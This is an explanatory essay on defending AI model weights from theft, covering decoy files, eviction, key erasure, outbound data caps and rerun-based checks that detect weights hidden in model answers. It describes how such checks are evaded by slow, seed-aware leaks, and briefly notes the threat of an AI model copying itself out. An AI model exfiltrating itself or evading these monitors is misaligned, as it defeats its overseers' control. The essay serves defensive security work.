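Waiting doesn't help an intruder who can't tell which files are real. A decoy, or canary, is a file or password that no employee has any reason to use, so the owner can treat any use of it as a probable intrusion. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes how to make one from a model file. Some model files use Pickle, a format that can run code when somebody opens the file. This is normally a security risk, but the owner can use it to add code that looks up a unique internet address.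 When an intruder loads the model, the lookup alerts the owner. The decoy can sit untouched for months, needs no maintenance and, if well placed, causes few false alarms.

Decoys put a thief at risk of detection however slowly the thief works. If the thief finds one real model and three convincing decoys and loads one of the four at random, there is a 75% chance that the first choice alerts the owner. Copying a decoy as large as the real model would also take the thief another month at 32 gigabytes a day.

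NVIDIA's decoy may raise the alarm too late, though. It works when somebody loads it, and a thief may do that only after copying it to another computer, perhaps along with the real model. A careful thief would load it on a machine with no internet connection, where the lookup would fail. The decoy also doesn't work in the safer formats NVIDIA recommends, which cannot run code. A fake password avoids some of these problems because the intruder has to try it on the owner's network, where the owner can record the attempt.

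Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has been testing decoys with real organisations, with positive results so far, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* adds that badly configured decoys can miss intruders and give their owners false confidence. It also reports that 90% of organisations would rather not reveal that they use decoys, although there is evidence that attackers become less confident when they know decoys are in use. A company that said it used decoys might therefore make a patient intruder hesitate over the real files too.

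## Responding to an attacker who is not in the building

When an alarm reveals a network intruder, there is usually nobody on site to catch. For a vault, the probability of neutralization is the chance that guards who arrive in time win, and *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* defines winning as complete physical control of the intruders. Guards can't physically control an intruder in another country, so the defender can only remove the intruder's access, which is called eviction. The intruder remains free to try again.

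### What eviction removes

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the network connection | Further copying and new commands from outside | Data already copied, stolen passwords, and hidden programs that can wait for the connection to return |
| Revoke passwords and access tokens | Logins that use the stolen ones | Hidden programs, and any accounts the intruder created that nobody has found |
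| Rebuild machines from clean copies | Hidden programs on those machines | Hidden programs on other machines, and often the flaw that let the intruder in |

Fully evicting an intruder from a network takes several steps. In 2020, intruders got into US government networks through a doctored update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, which tells agencies to follow its steps in order, starting by cutting the network off from the internet. Agencies then reset the password of the account that Windows uses to validate all other logins, and do it twice, because Windows still accepts the previous password after one reset. After that they remove known malware, rebuild affected machines, replace passwords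 and keys on everything from staff accounts to routers, and restart every server and workstation. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* warns that the intruders had left backdoors so they could return, and that evicting them fully would be costly and complex.

An eviction fails if the defender misses a single way in. If an intruder has three ways in and the defender has an independent 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. The odds are worse for some hiding places. Kutscher reports that backdoors such as BRICKSTORM, which spies hid on network appliances, routinely survive standard clean-ups.

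A quick response can also make eviction harder. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, says that a partial response may alert the intruders and prevent their complete removal. Some intruders break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to watch for signs that they have been noticed. The advisory suggests finding out how far they have spread, where possible, and then closing all their access routes at once.

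Guards at a vault never do worse by arriving sooner, but a network defender who acts on the first alarm may lose track of the intruder. During a week of quiet investigation, though, a thief copying 32 gigabytes a day, the best rate in the earlier illustration, could take 224 gigabytes, about a quarter of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It makes sense to block access to model weights immediately and investigate the rest of the network afterwards. The owner cannot recall a stolen copy, so this is worth doing even if it warns the intruder and the owner has to repeat a failed eviction.

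Jermaine Roebuck of CISA, quoted by MeriTalk, says organisations have long struggled to choose the right steps for evicting an intruder and put them in the right order. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced software that builds an eviction plan by matching countermeasures from a database to what the intruder has done.

### When a failed attempt costs little

An evicted attacker can come back. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

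1 − 0.95^n

which is 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50. A burglar rarely gets that many, because some failed attempts end in capture.

To see how much capture matters, let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that a failed one ends in capture. Each attempt then leads to success, capture or another attempt. An attacker who continues until one of the first two happens eventually succeeds with probability

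s / (s + (1 − s) × c)

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success (s) and the attacker keeps trying until they succeed or are captured. If 90% of failed attempts end in capture, the attacker eventually succeeds 5.5% of the time. That rises to 34% if 10% of failures end in capture, and to 84% if 1% do. If nobody ever captures the attacker, they will eventually succeed.

These figures are too pessimistic when the attempts aren't independent. For example, if 95% of attackers lack the skill to get in and the other 5% succeed the first time, one attacker's chance of getting in would still be 5% after 50 attempts. But the chance that at least one of 50 different attackers gets in would be 92%.

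An attacker can also lose a secret flaw with each attempt, because a defender who detects the attack may learn which flaw was used, patch it and share the details with other companies. An attacker who starts with five secret flaws and loses one per attempt gets five tries, with a 23% chance of success overall. This protection weakens as flaws become cheaper to find, and AI models have begun finding new ones.

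The defender may learn enough from each attempt to make the next one harder. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds when the first has a 5% chance and later ones have the same or a lower chance.

| Attempts | Chance stays at 5% | Chance falls by a tenth after each failure | Chance halves after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 19% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 40% | 10% |

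If the chance of success halves with each attempt, the attacker's total chance never exceeds 10%, however many attempts follow. But a defender learns only from attempts that somebody notices and investigates. Attackers learn too, and IC3's advisory warns that a response on one network may lead the intruders to hide more carefully on others.

### How often intruders are caught

In *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report for the American think tank Third Way, Eoyang, Peters and colleagues compared arrests for computer crime with complaints to the FBI's complaint center. In 2016 the center received 298,728 complaints, and federal, state and local agencies made roughly 900 arrests, about 0.3% of the number of complaints. After allowing for victims who never report, Eoyang and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.05%.

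The comparison is crude because many of the complaints involved fraud without a break-in, the FBI's share of the arrests is an estimate based on earlier years, and one arrested person may be responsible for hundreds of complaints. Counting only identity theft, personal data breaches, ransomware and malware reduces the complaints to 49,907 and raises the ratio to about 1.8%. The persistent attacker in the formula would eventually succeed 95% of the time if the chance of capture after a failed attempt were 0.3%, and 75% of the time if it were 1.8%. The real chance of capture is probably lower, because victims have less reason to report a failed attempt.

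Newer figures are no more encouraging. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* reports that US federal courts sentenced 2,590 people for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web between 2014 and 2021, or about 324 a year. In 2025 the FBI received more than a million complaints of cybercrime. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, found that arrests made up 29% of the law-enforcement actions against cybercrime it recorded, but that figure doesn't measure how many intruders escape. The numbers behind it are small, with 22 arrests for extortion and 19 for hacking, according to The Hacker News' *One view on the scattered fight against cybercrime* (2026).

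Ordinary thieves usually get away too. In England and Wales, police charged or summoned a suspect in 4.7% of residential burglaries and 8.9% of non-residential ones in the year to March 2025, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. The next bulletin, *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026), puts the figure for all theft at 9.1% and reports that police closed 69.4% of theft cases without identifying a suspect.

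Shoplifting had a charge rate of 18.5% in the year to March 2025, compared with an average of 2.5% for other thefts. The Home Office suggests this may be because shops have cameras and staff sometimes detain the thief on the premises. Sites with armed guards should be better than shops at catching people who come to steal, but a remote intruder avoids being filmed or detained there.

Police can still catch some foreign intruders when they travel. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, in July 2025, and Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* says the charges concern intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021, some aimed at COVID-19 research, so the arrest came four years after the last of them. *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States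 to face charges* (Cluley, 2026) reports that Xu has pleaded not guilty and says the police detained the wrong man.

An intruder who stays at home in Russia or China faces much less risk of arrest, because neither country has an extradition treaty with the United States. TechTarget lists several leaders of criminal groups whom US prosecutors have charged but nobody has arrested. Police have tried seizing the groups' servers instead. Ransom payments to LockBit fell 79% in the months after one such operation in 2024, although the number of active ransomware groups rose from 98 that year to 138 in 2025. Seizures hurt a gang that needs servers and a reputation to collect ransoms. A government agency that wants one copy of a model has less to lose, so the threat of arrest is a poor substitute for capture at the scene against the attackers best equipped to steal weights.

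### Cutting the link and erasing the key

A network defender can respond without travelling. The police at the Louvre lost time by going to the wrong place, but software can close a connection within milliseconds of an alarm. If closing a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 10 milliseconds, the thief gets another 125 megabytes, or about 0.014% of V4-Pro's weights.

A response that fast makes late alarms useful. In the vault example, the best sensor didn't count because its alarm came ten seconds too late. If the response took a hundredth of a second, that sensor would count and P_I would rise from 0.90 to 0.99. Adding an exit sensor that detected 90% of thieves would raise it to 0.999. On a network, the exit is the outbound connection, which every remote thief has to use. A sensor there works for a large file but not for a stolen password.

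The owner can also destroy whatever the thief is about to take. A museum that did this would lose the painting, but a company with another copy of its weights loses only the time needed to reload them. Overwriting 865 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second takes more than 14 minutes, which may be too long. If the weights are stored in encrypted form, the owner can instead erase the key, which is quicker because the key is only 128 or 256 bits. The thief may still get the encrypted file but cannot realistically guess the key.

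FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices and software that handle encryption keys, has four levels. At Level 3, a device with doors or removable covers must detect when somebody opens them and immediately erase, or "zeroize", its unprotected keys. At Level 4, tamper sensors surround the whole device, so drilling through the case also triggers the erasure. One common design keeps the key in battery-powered memory behind a mesh of fine wires. If a drill breaks a wire, a circuit wipes the memory, even if the device is unplugged.

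*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI companies. It is a draft from a non-profit task force that wants these companies to be able to withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. It requires at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. AI chips are harder to protect because the weights have to be unencrypted while a chip is using them. The draft therefore extends tamper protection to the chip's processing cores and memory, and says the response to tampering may include zeroization. It notes that makers of current commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against.

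Erasing a key does not stop an attacker from using a decrypted copy they have already taken. The owner also needs a backup of the key, or an erasure would leave them with no usable copy of the model. A thief may go after that backup instead. Someone who only wants to cause damage could set off the erasure, so the owner should test how long it takes to restore the model before letting a sensor trigger one.

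### False alarms and who may disconnect

Cutting a link is quick, but having software do it at every alarm would mostly interrupt legitimate transfers, because they are common and thefts are rare. Suppose a company makes 100,000 outbound transfers a day and a thief tries to copy its weights once a year. Suppose also that its detector catches 99% of thefts and wrongly flags one legitimate transfer in a thousand. The detector would raise 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year, and about one true alarm a year, so only about one alarm in 37,000 would be real. If each alarm disconnected the whole site for ten minutes, and the interruptions never overlapped, the site would be offline for almost 17 hours a day.

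The same detector is much more useful where there are fewer legitimate transfers. Suppose it watches only the machines that store the weights, which the thief can't avoid and which make ten legitimate transfers a day. It then raises fewer than four false alarms a year, and about one alarm in five is real.

Whether to disconnect also depends on what is at stake. Cutting the link is worthwhile if

chance that the alarm is real × loss prevented > cost of disconnecting

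If a theft would cost $100 million and an interruption costs $50,000, disconnecting after an alarm from the first detector isn't worthwhile, because it prevents an expected loss of only about $2,700. Disconnecting after an alarm from the second detector prevents an expected loss of about $21 million, so it is worth the interruption. A company can make interruptions less costly by cutting off only the weight storage and keeping its service to customers running.

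An attacker can exploit automatic disconnection, for instance by triggering alarms until staff tire of the interruptions and switch it off. Limiting automatic disconnection to a few quiet connections makes this harder.

People are slower but can consider what else a disconnection would break. CISA advises agencies to assess the effect on critical functions before they start an eviction, and makes reconnection depend on senior leaders' confidence in the work. This process is reasonable for a clean-up that takes days, but too slow to stop a transfer that takes minutes. Hugging Face's two-day response to the AI agents would also have been too slow, although that includes the time it took to notice them.

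Requiring two people to approve a disconnection would slow it down further. The draft SL5 standard calls for two people to authorize important operations on the weights, but it also repeats a warning from the US government's catalogue of security controls to consider the risk of such a rule where safety depends on an immediate response. A company can resolve this by letting any one person on duty, or the software itself, disconnect the weights, while requiring two people to reconnect or export them. Disconnecting the weights by mistake would interrupt some service, which is less serious than a mistaken export that may be permanent.

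### Thieves who have to come in person

A thief can avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a drive. Someone who walks out of a data centre in five minutes with V4-Pro in a pocket has moved data at about 23 gigabits per second. A company that cuts or slows its outbound links therefore still needs guards, who can respond to this kind of theft as they would at a vault. If they stop the thief at the door, they recover the drive, which undoes the theft if nobody has made another copy. They can also hold the thief for the police.

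The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues treats the rooms that hold protected models, which it calls Red Zones, much like vaults. It recommends outer layers such as fences and controlled areas, so that an intruder is likely to set off an alarm before reaching the room. It requires continuous walls, floors and ceilings, motion detectors inside the room, and a pair of interlocking doors at each entrance so that nobody can slip in behind an employee.

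The draft also requires guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, and within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. The containers add delay, so the guards can take longer. These limits come from US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They suit documents and drives in a safe better than running servers, which nobody can lock in a container at night.

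Employees are harder to stop because they have a reason to be inside. Under the draft, only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Suppose 50 people have that clearance and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights. There is a 39% chance that at least one is willing but only a 9% chance that at least two are, and those two would still have to find each other and arrange to work together. Rotating the pairs makes that harder. The two-person rule helps less if one thief can recruit or deceive a colleague.

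Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to counter a capable foreign state, and suggest that governments may have to help. They leave open whether a company's own security chief can meaningfully certify its rooms. Arrest is a more realistic threat to employees than to intruders abroad. For example, police could reach Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied Google's files, at his home in the United States, though his sentence of just under a year may not deter everyone.

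Some drives have to leave the building for legitimate reasons. The draft limits how much data can leave the isolated networks that hold the weights, and requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. Moving a model to another site then involves couriers, locked containers and a record of who has the drive. If the decryption key travels separately, a thief who robs the courier gets only encrypted data.

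Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the draft requires shielded racks that cut those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding forces an eavesdropper to come closer, where guards are more likely to notice. Guards can't stop somebody from building a backdoor into a chip at the factory, so the draft also asks companies to check their suppliers and to inspect critical components with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before using them.

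## Limiting outbound data as a delay that can be calculated

Most delays on a computer network depend on the attacker's skill and preparation. A cap on outbound data delays everyone equally, because a thief of model weights has to get a very large file through it, and a more skilful thief can't send data any faster. If the file is S gigabytes and the egress limit lets out r gigabytes a day, then

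minimum copying time = S / r

If outbound data is limited to 5 gigabytes a day, copying DeepSeek's 865-gigabyte V4-Pro would take at least 173 days. Such a limit is the closest network equivalent to a door that has been tested for how long it resists attack. The owner can measure the delay by trying to send a large file, and can lengthen it by lowering the limit. A thief can't get the slow part done beforehand on a private computer, because the weights are still on the owner's systems. The limit also applies to an AI model trying to copy itself out, a threat that Thiergart and colleagues include in their draft SL5 standard.

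The calculated delay is only as accurate as the values used for S and r. A thief can reduce S by compressing the weights, and r must include every route out.

### Large keys and narrow exits

Cryptographers worked with this idea long before anyone applied it to AI. The bounded-retrieval model, from the mid-2000s, assumes that a malicious program on the victim's computer can read everything there but can send out only a limited amount of data. The defender therefore makes the secret key too large to send out within that limit. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016) turned this into a practical method in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*. The key might fill many gigabytes, but encryption stays fast because each message uses only a small random sample of the key's bits.

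Suppose a message needs 200 bits of a key and a thief has copied half of the key. Each bit has a 50% chance of being in the copied half, and the thief can guess a missing bit correctly half of the time, so the chance of getting all 200 right is 0.75^200, or about one in 10^25. A thief who copies well-chosen summaries of the key instead of the bits themselves can do better, and Bellare, Kane and Rogaway calculated a limit on how much better.

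Model weights are already large, so an AI company gets some of this protection without adding anything. The protection is weaker than for a big random key, which can't be compressed and is nearly worthless if a thief gets only half of it. A thief can compress weights, and an incomplete model may still be useful.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping the total data that a company uploads from its inference servers, the machines that run a model for users. With a low enough cap, even an attacker who fully controlled those servers could not get the weights out. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published the same year, set out the scale that companies now use to describe such defences: SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals making a moderate effort, SL3 crime syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by the most cyber-capable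 institutions, and SL5 most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

### Caps in use and caps on paper

RAND and Greenblatt made recommendations, while Anthropic has put a cap on outbound data into operation. It announced the cap in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the control as preliminary and experimental. The cap restricts the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

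The May 2025 version therefore relied heavily on detection. Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough "over time" that even an attacker who had otherwise largely taken over its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before somebody noticed. It also named networks with no outside connection as a possible later step. The company reported that setting limits had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to work out how data was leaving its systems.

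Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, and put sophisticated state attackers out of scope. These state attackers are the most able to stay hidden for months, so a cap on outbound data that slowed only criminals would not cover the case where a long delay matters most.

The draft SL5 standard, proposed by Thiergart and colleagues, goes further. Hardware would enforce the cap on outbound data, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it, and the cap would have to hold even if nobody detects the theft. Each company would choose a cap that makes copying the weights infeasible within an acceptable time.

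This design suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research and doesn't sell access to it. Such a company can save bandwidth by keeping the systems that need a lot of data on the same side of the cap as the weights, and by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. It can also send out only a plan for an experiment and let a less capable model outside write the code.

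### How long a hidden copy would take

Brown and colleagues estimated the copying time for a company that does sell access. Their thief has taken over an inference server, but the owner inspects outgoing traffic and lets through only what looks like an answer to a customer. The thief therefore opens accounts, asks questions and hides pieces of the weights in the answers. The time needed, in days, is

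T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

For a service that sends only text, the estimate assumes ten pages per user per day, or 240,000 bits. It also assumes that a company with 100 million daily users would notice if more than 0.2% of the accounts were fake, so N is at most 200,000, and that s is no more than 10%. Multiplying these figures gives an upper bound of 4.8 gigabits, or 600 megabytes, a day. The model used in the estimate is roughly the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters that take up 28.8 trillion bits.

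At that rate, copying the full model takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If the thief first compresses it 32-fold, copying takes 187.5 days. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% (0.999^6000) to about 83% (0.999^187.5) under the same cap.

The 32-fold figure is slightly higher than the compression Brown and colleagues fully tested, about 28-fold on their 1.5-billion-parameter model and less than 11-fold on the 7-billion-parameter one. Larger models may be easier to compress. When they compressed a 70-billion-parameter model 160-fold, the weights stayed close to their original values, but they did not fully test whether the model still worked. If a model of GPT-4's size could be compressed that much and still work, copying it would take 37.5 days, and the chance of success would rise to 96%.

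Owners can do little to stop a thief from compressing the weights. Brown and colleagues trained a small model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but the compressed copy was only 3% to 10% larger. In the 187.5-day example, that would add between six and 19 days.

If a company also kept the thief to 20,000 accounts instead of 200,000, the compressed theft would take 1,875 days, and its chance of success would fall from 83% to 15%.

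### The last useful alarm

Brown and colleagues leave response time out of their model. Suppose that after an alarm the owner needs one day to confirm the theft and cut the connection. The last useful alarm then comes 186.5 days into the 187.5-day theft, when the thief has 600 megabytes left to copy out of 112.5 gigabytes. At the vault, the critical detection point was a door. For weights behind a cap, it is an amount of data:

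data already copied at the critical detection point = S − r × response time

Each day before that point works like another sensor with a 0.1% chance of triggering, so the probability of interruption is

P_I = 1 − 0.999^186.5 ≈ 17%

If the owner took two weeks to respond instead of one day, P_I would fall only to 16%. Response time mattered more in the vault example, where a 20-second difference changed the chance of failure tenfold, because the whole theft lasted a few minutes. When a cap on outbound data stretches the theft to six months, the owner gains far more from better detection than from a faster response. Raising P_I to 90% would require a daily detection chance of about 1.2%, 12 times the assumed value.

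Without a cap on outbound data, the compressed copy would cross a one-gigabit connection in 15 minutes. An owner who needed a day to respond would be too late to stop the theft, even if the alarm sounded when the first byte left.

An alarm on day 186 would still be in time to stop the theft by this definition, but the thief would already have 99% of the compressed model. An owner who considers losing half the model serious has to stop the thief by day 93.75. That moves the critical detection point to day 92.75 and reduces P_I to about 9%.

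The weakest input is the constant 0.1% daily chance of detection, which Brown and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Multiplying this chance across days treats each day as an independent test. But an intruder who has gone unnoticed for a year may have found a place where the owner's monitoring doesn't work, in which case a longer delay helps only if the extra days give the owner new ways to detect the intruder. If half of all intruders were undetectable in this way, the thief's chance of copying the uncompressed model in 6,000 days would be about 50%, not 0.2%.

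### A cap for the patient thief

In the earlier illustration, a thief who could choose how fast to copy 1,000 gigabytes did best at about 32 gigabytes a day, escaping detection 94% of the time. A cap of 50 gigabytes a day would not affect this thief, but a cap below about 32 gigabytes would force the thief to stay longer than is best for avoiding detection. The table uses the same hazard formula, and its last two columns are for a thief who first shrinks the weights tenfold.

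| Cap (GB a day) | Days for 1,000 GB | Chance of escape | Days for 100 GB | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 94% | 3 | 99% |
| 5 | 200 | 81% | 20 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 14% | 200 | 82% |

A cap of 5 gigabytes a day makes the theft take six times as long but adds little protection. At these speeds, nearly all of the thief's risk comes from being on the network. The example puts that risk at 0.1% a day, which adds up to only about 20% over 200 days. A cap of 0.5 gigabytes a day works because the theft then takes five and a half years. Compressing the weights tenfold cancels the whole benefit of lowering the cap from 5 gigabytes to 0.5.

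If the owner cannot detect an intruder who stays in the system, a cap on outbound data only delays the loss. That delay may be enough if the model's useful life ends before the intruder finishes copying the weights.

### Fitting legitimate traffic under the cap

Half a gigabyte a day is far too little for a popular service. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) studies limits on traffic between machines inside a data centre, which governments might use to check that a company is not training new models. It roughly estimates that 72 chips running DeepSeek's R1 model produce up to 1.4 megabytes of output a second, or about 120 gigabytes a day. R1's weights take up 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits each, so those chips could send out as much data as the model contains in about 11 days. A company with a hundred such groups of chips could do it in less than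 three hours.

Greenblatt's post treats this as a core assumption of the method. The discussion below it includes an estimate that a company's total outflow is probably comparable in size to its best model. One commenter calculated how quickly a 640-gigabyte model could leak if a thief can hide 128 bytes in each session. It would take more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but only about five months at a billion.

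The owner can lower the cap by making the legitimate traffic smaller. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that having a model rewrite its answers more concisely, and then compressing them, reduced them to about 3% of their original size. The owner can also reduce the share of the traffic that a thief can use.

### Checking answers against a trusted rerun

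A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose almost the same tokens. A compromised server that hides data in its answers has to change some of the tokens, and the second computer can detect the changes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a checking system built on this principle.

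Even without tampering, reruns don't match perfectly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the recorded points, every answer that had reached that point continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8% for a Llama model on their own machines. A thief can hide data only where the checker would accept more than one token.

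Counting the tokens that the checker would accept at each position puts a ceiling on how much data a thief can send, however the thief hides it. A position where the checker would accept only one token can carry no information. A position where it would accept two can carry one bit, compared with about 16 bits when any token in the vocabulary is allowed. Adding up the bits across all positions gives the most that any thief could send without failing the check.

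For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the ceiling on stolen data was less than 0.5% of the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a one-terabyte model, on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, would take over 200 days to copy instead of about one. They assume that the thief could otherwise use all of the traffic. Brown and colleagues assume at most a tenth, so the improvement in their example would be nearer 20-fold, and stealing the compressed model would take about 3,750 days instead of 187.5. This comparison is rough because the two papers measure traffic differently.

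Checking takes fairly little compute because the checker already has the whole answer, so it can evaluate every token in a single pass instead of generating them one at a time. It also only needs to examine a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

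Rinberg and colleagues give two false-positive rates for the Qwen result, below 10^-2 (1%) in the abstract and 10^-2 percent (0.01%) in the introduction. These rates apply to single tokens, so the chance of a false flag grows with the length of the answer. If the errors are independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag at the lower rate and more than a 99% chance at the higher one. An owner could tolerate the lower rate by holding back each flagged answer and generating it again.

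Their guarantee also depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The checking computer is honest, runs trusted code and is not itself a way to get the weights out.
- A secure log records every prompt, answer and seed, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
- The thief can't predict or influence which answers the checker will examine.
- The thief can't choose the random numbers.
- Every message that leaves answers a request that came in, and nothing leaves by another channel, such as the timing of the replies.

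An attacker who has taken over the inference servers may try to take over the checker too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checker almost entirely disconnected, which is practical because it doesn't have to keep up with customer requests. It also needs to send out very little, so the owner can cap its outbound data much more tightly than that of the servers it checks.

A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), found that the original rule makes a poor alarm. The alarm was raised at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. In simulated runs of 250 answers, it went off in at least 98% of the runs without theft on each of four models. It also missed every theft by an attacker who didn't know the seed, because the rule classed that attacker's changes as only suspicious.

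The paper's own test adds up weak evidence across many answers. It keeps the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long it runs, as long as the prompts, model and equipment stay similar to those used to set it up. It detected every simulated theft by attackers who did not know the seed, typically within six to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed and leaked data very slowly sometimes evaded it. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the test caught none of them within 250 answers, even at the fastest leak rate tried, about 0.03 bits per token. On a different Qwen model of similar size, it caught all of them at a slightly lower leak rate.

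If Brown and colleagues' thief leaked 0.03 bits per token through all 200,000 accounts, copying the compressed model would take about 60 years. At the same rate, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Checking and capping the traffic can therefore greatly delay the theft of weights but hardly delay the theft of keys.

### Small models and large answers

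A cap on outbound data works best when the model is much larger than the answers. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and call for other controls where it does not hold. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so copying it out under a cap of 5 gigabytes a day would take less than three days.

A service would send more data if its users received images, speech or video as well as text, and Brown and colleagues estimated how much. The times below are calculated from their figures and assume the same number of accounts and the same 10% share for hidden data.

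| What each user receives in a day | Most a thief can copy in a day | Full model | Model shrunk 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 187.5 days |
| Text and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23,000 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

One image a day makes the theft about 50 times faster. With speech, a thief can copy the compressed model in 4.4 hours, so an owner who needs a day to respond has no critical detection point once copying begins. With video, this holds even for the full model.

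The video row describes a possible future product in which users talk to a moving figure for half an hour a day. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, short video clips used less bandwidth than images because the chips took so long to produce each clip. Video could become a bigger problem than images as chips get faster.

Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and sound. The language model would send those systems only text, over an internal link with a low data cap, and they would send the large files to the customer. This protects the language model's weights, but the weights of the image or video model would still be behind the higher cap.

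### Training at more than one site

Companies that train one model in several buildings have to send large amounts of data between the buildings. The copies of the model learn from different examples and then exchange corrections, usually one for every parameter. For a model of R1's size, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that one exchange takes about 1.34 terabytes. At 5 gigabytes a day, that exchange would last 268 days, but training normally requires one every few seconds.

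Some methods exchange corrections much less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two machines that exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, which reduced the traffic between them from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. That is still about six times the model's size of 16 gigabytes, so a cap loose enough for this kind of training would also let the weights through.

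Thiergart and colleagues therefore require all the machines in a protected group to be in one building, and they forbid direct network connections between groups. They suggest, as a speculative example, that sites might exchange updates once a day on the encrypted drives that the draft requires for large transfers. They admit that training across several sites may be infeasible under the rule. They have not settled whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection well enough against a capable state to make the rule unnecessary.

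### Routes that bypass the cap

A company also has to move finished weights from where it trained them to the servers that use them. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit that ordinary use stayed under. If the company lifts the cap for such transfers, a thief can try to trigger the same exception. Anthropic's 2025 report lists reducing the exceptions to its security controls as a next step.

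The cap on outbound data also has to cover the whole company. If 20 data centres each hold the weights and can each send out 5 gigabytes a day, a thief who has broken into all of them can copy a different part from each, for a total of 100 gigabytes a day. Stealing a 1,000-gigabyte model then takes ten days instead of 200. Rinberg and colleagues describe an extreme case where 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, possibly before any person can react.

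Developers' tools may also let an employee with valid credentials, or someone who has stolen them, copy a complete model from a training machine to outside storage without going through the inference servers. A thief can also carry a drive out of the building, which guards have to prevent because the cap limits only data sent over the network.

Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief could combine a stolen key with an encrypted backup copied from a poorly protected storage service. The key is small enough to get through almost any cap. The theft could then take only as long as copying the backup, even though dividing the size of the model by the cap would give months or years. An owner can prevent this by putting the backups behind a cap too, or by keeping the keys in a device that never releases them.

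### Imitating the model from its answers

A competitor may not need the weights. In distillation, someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model to give similar answers. This requires no break-in because the data leaves through the channel the company built for its customers.

A cap on outbound data barely slows an attacker who is collecting the model's answers. At two bytes per token, a billion tokens of answers take up 2 gigabytes, which would pass through a cap of 5 gigabytes a day in less than ten hours. Comparing the answers with a trusted rerun doesn't help either, because every answer is genuine.

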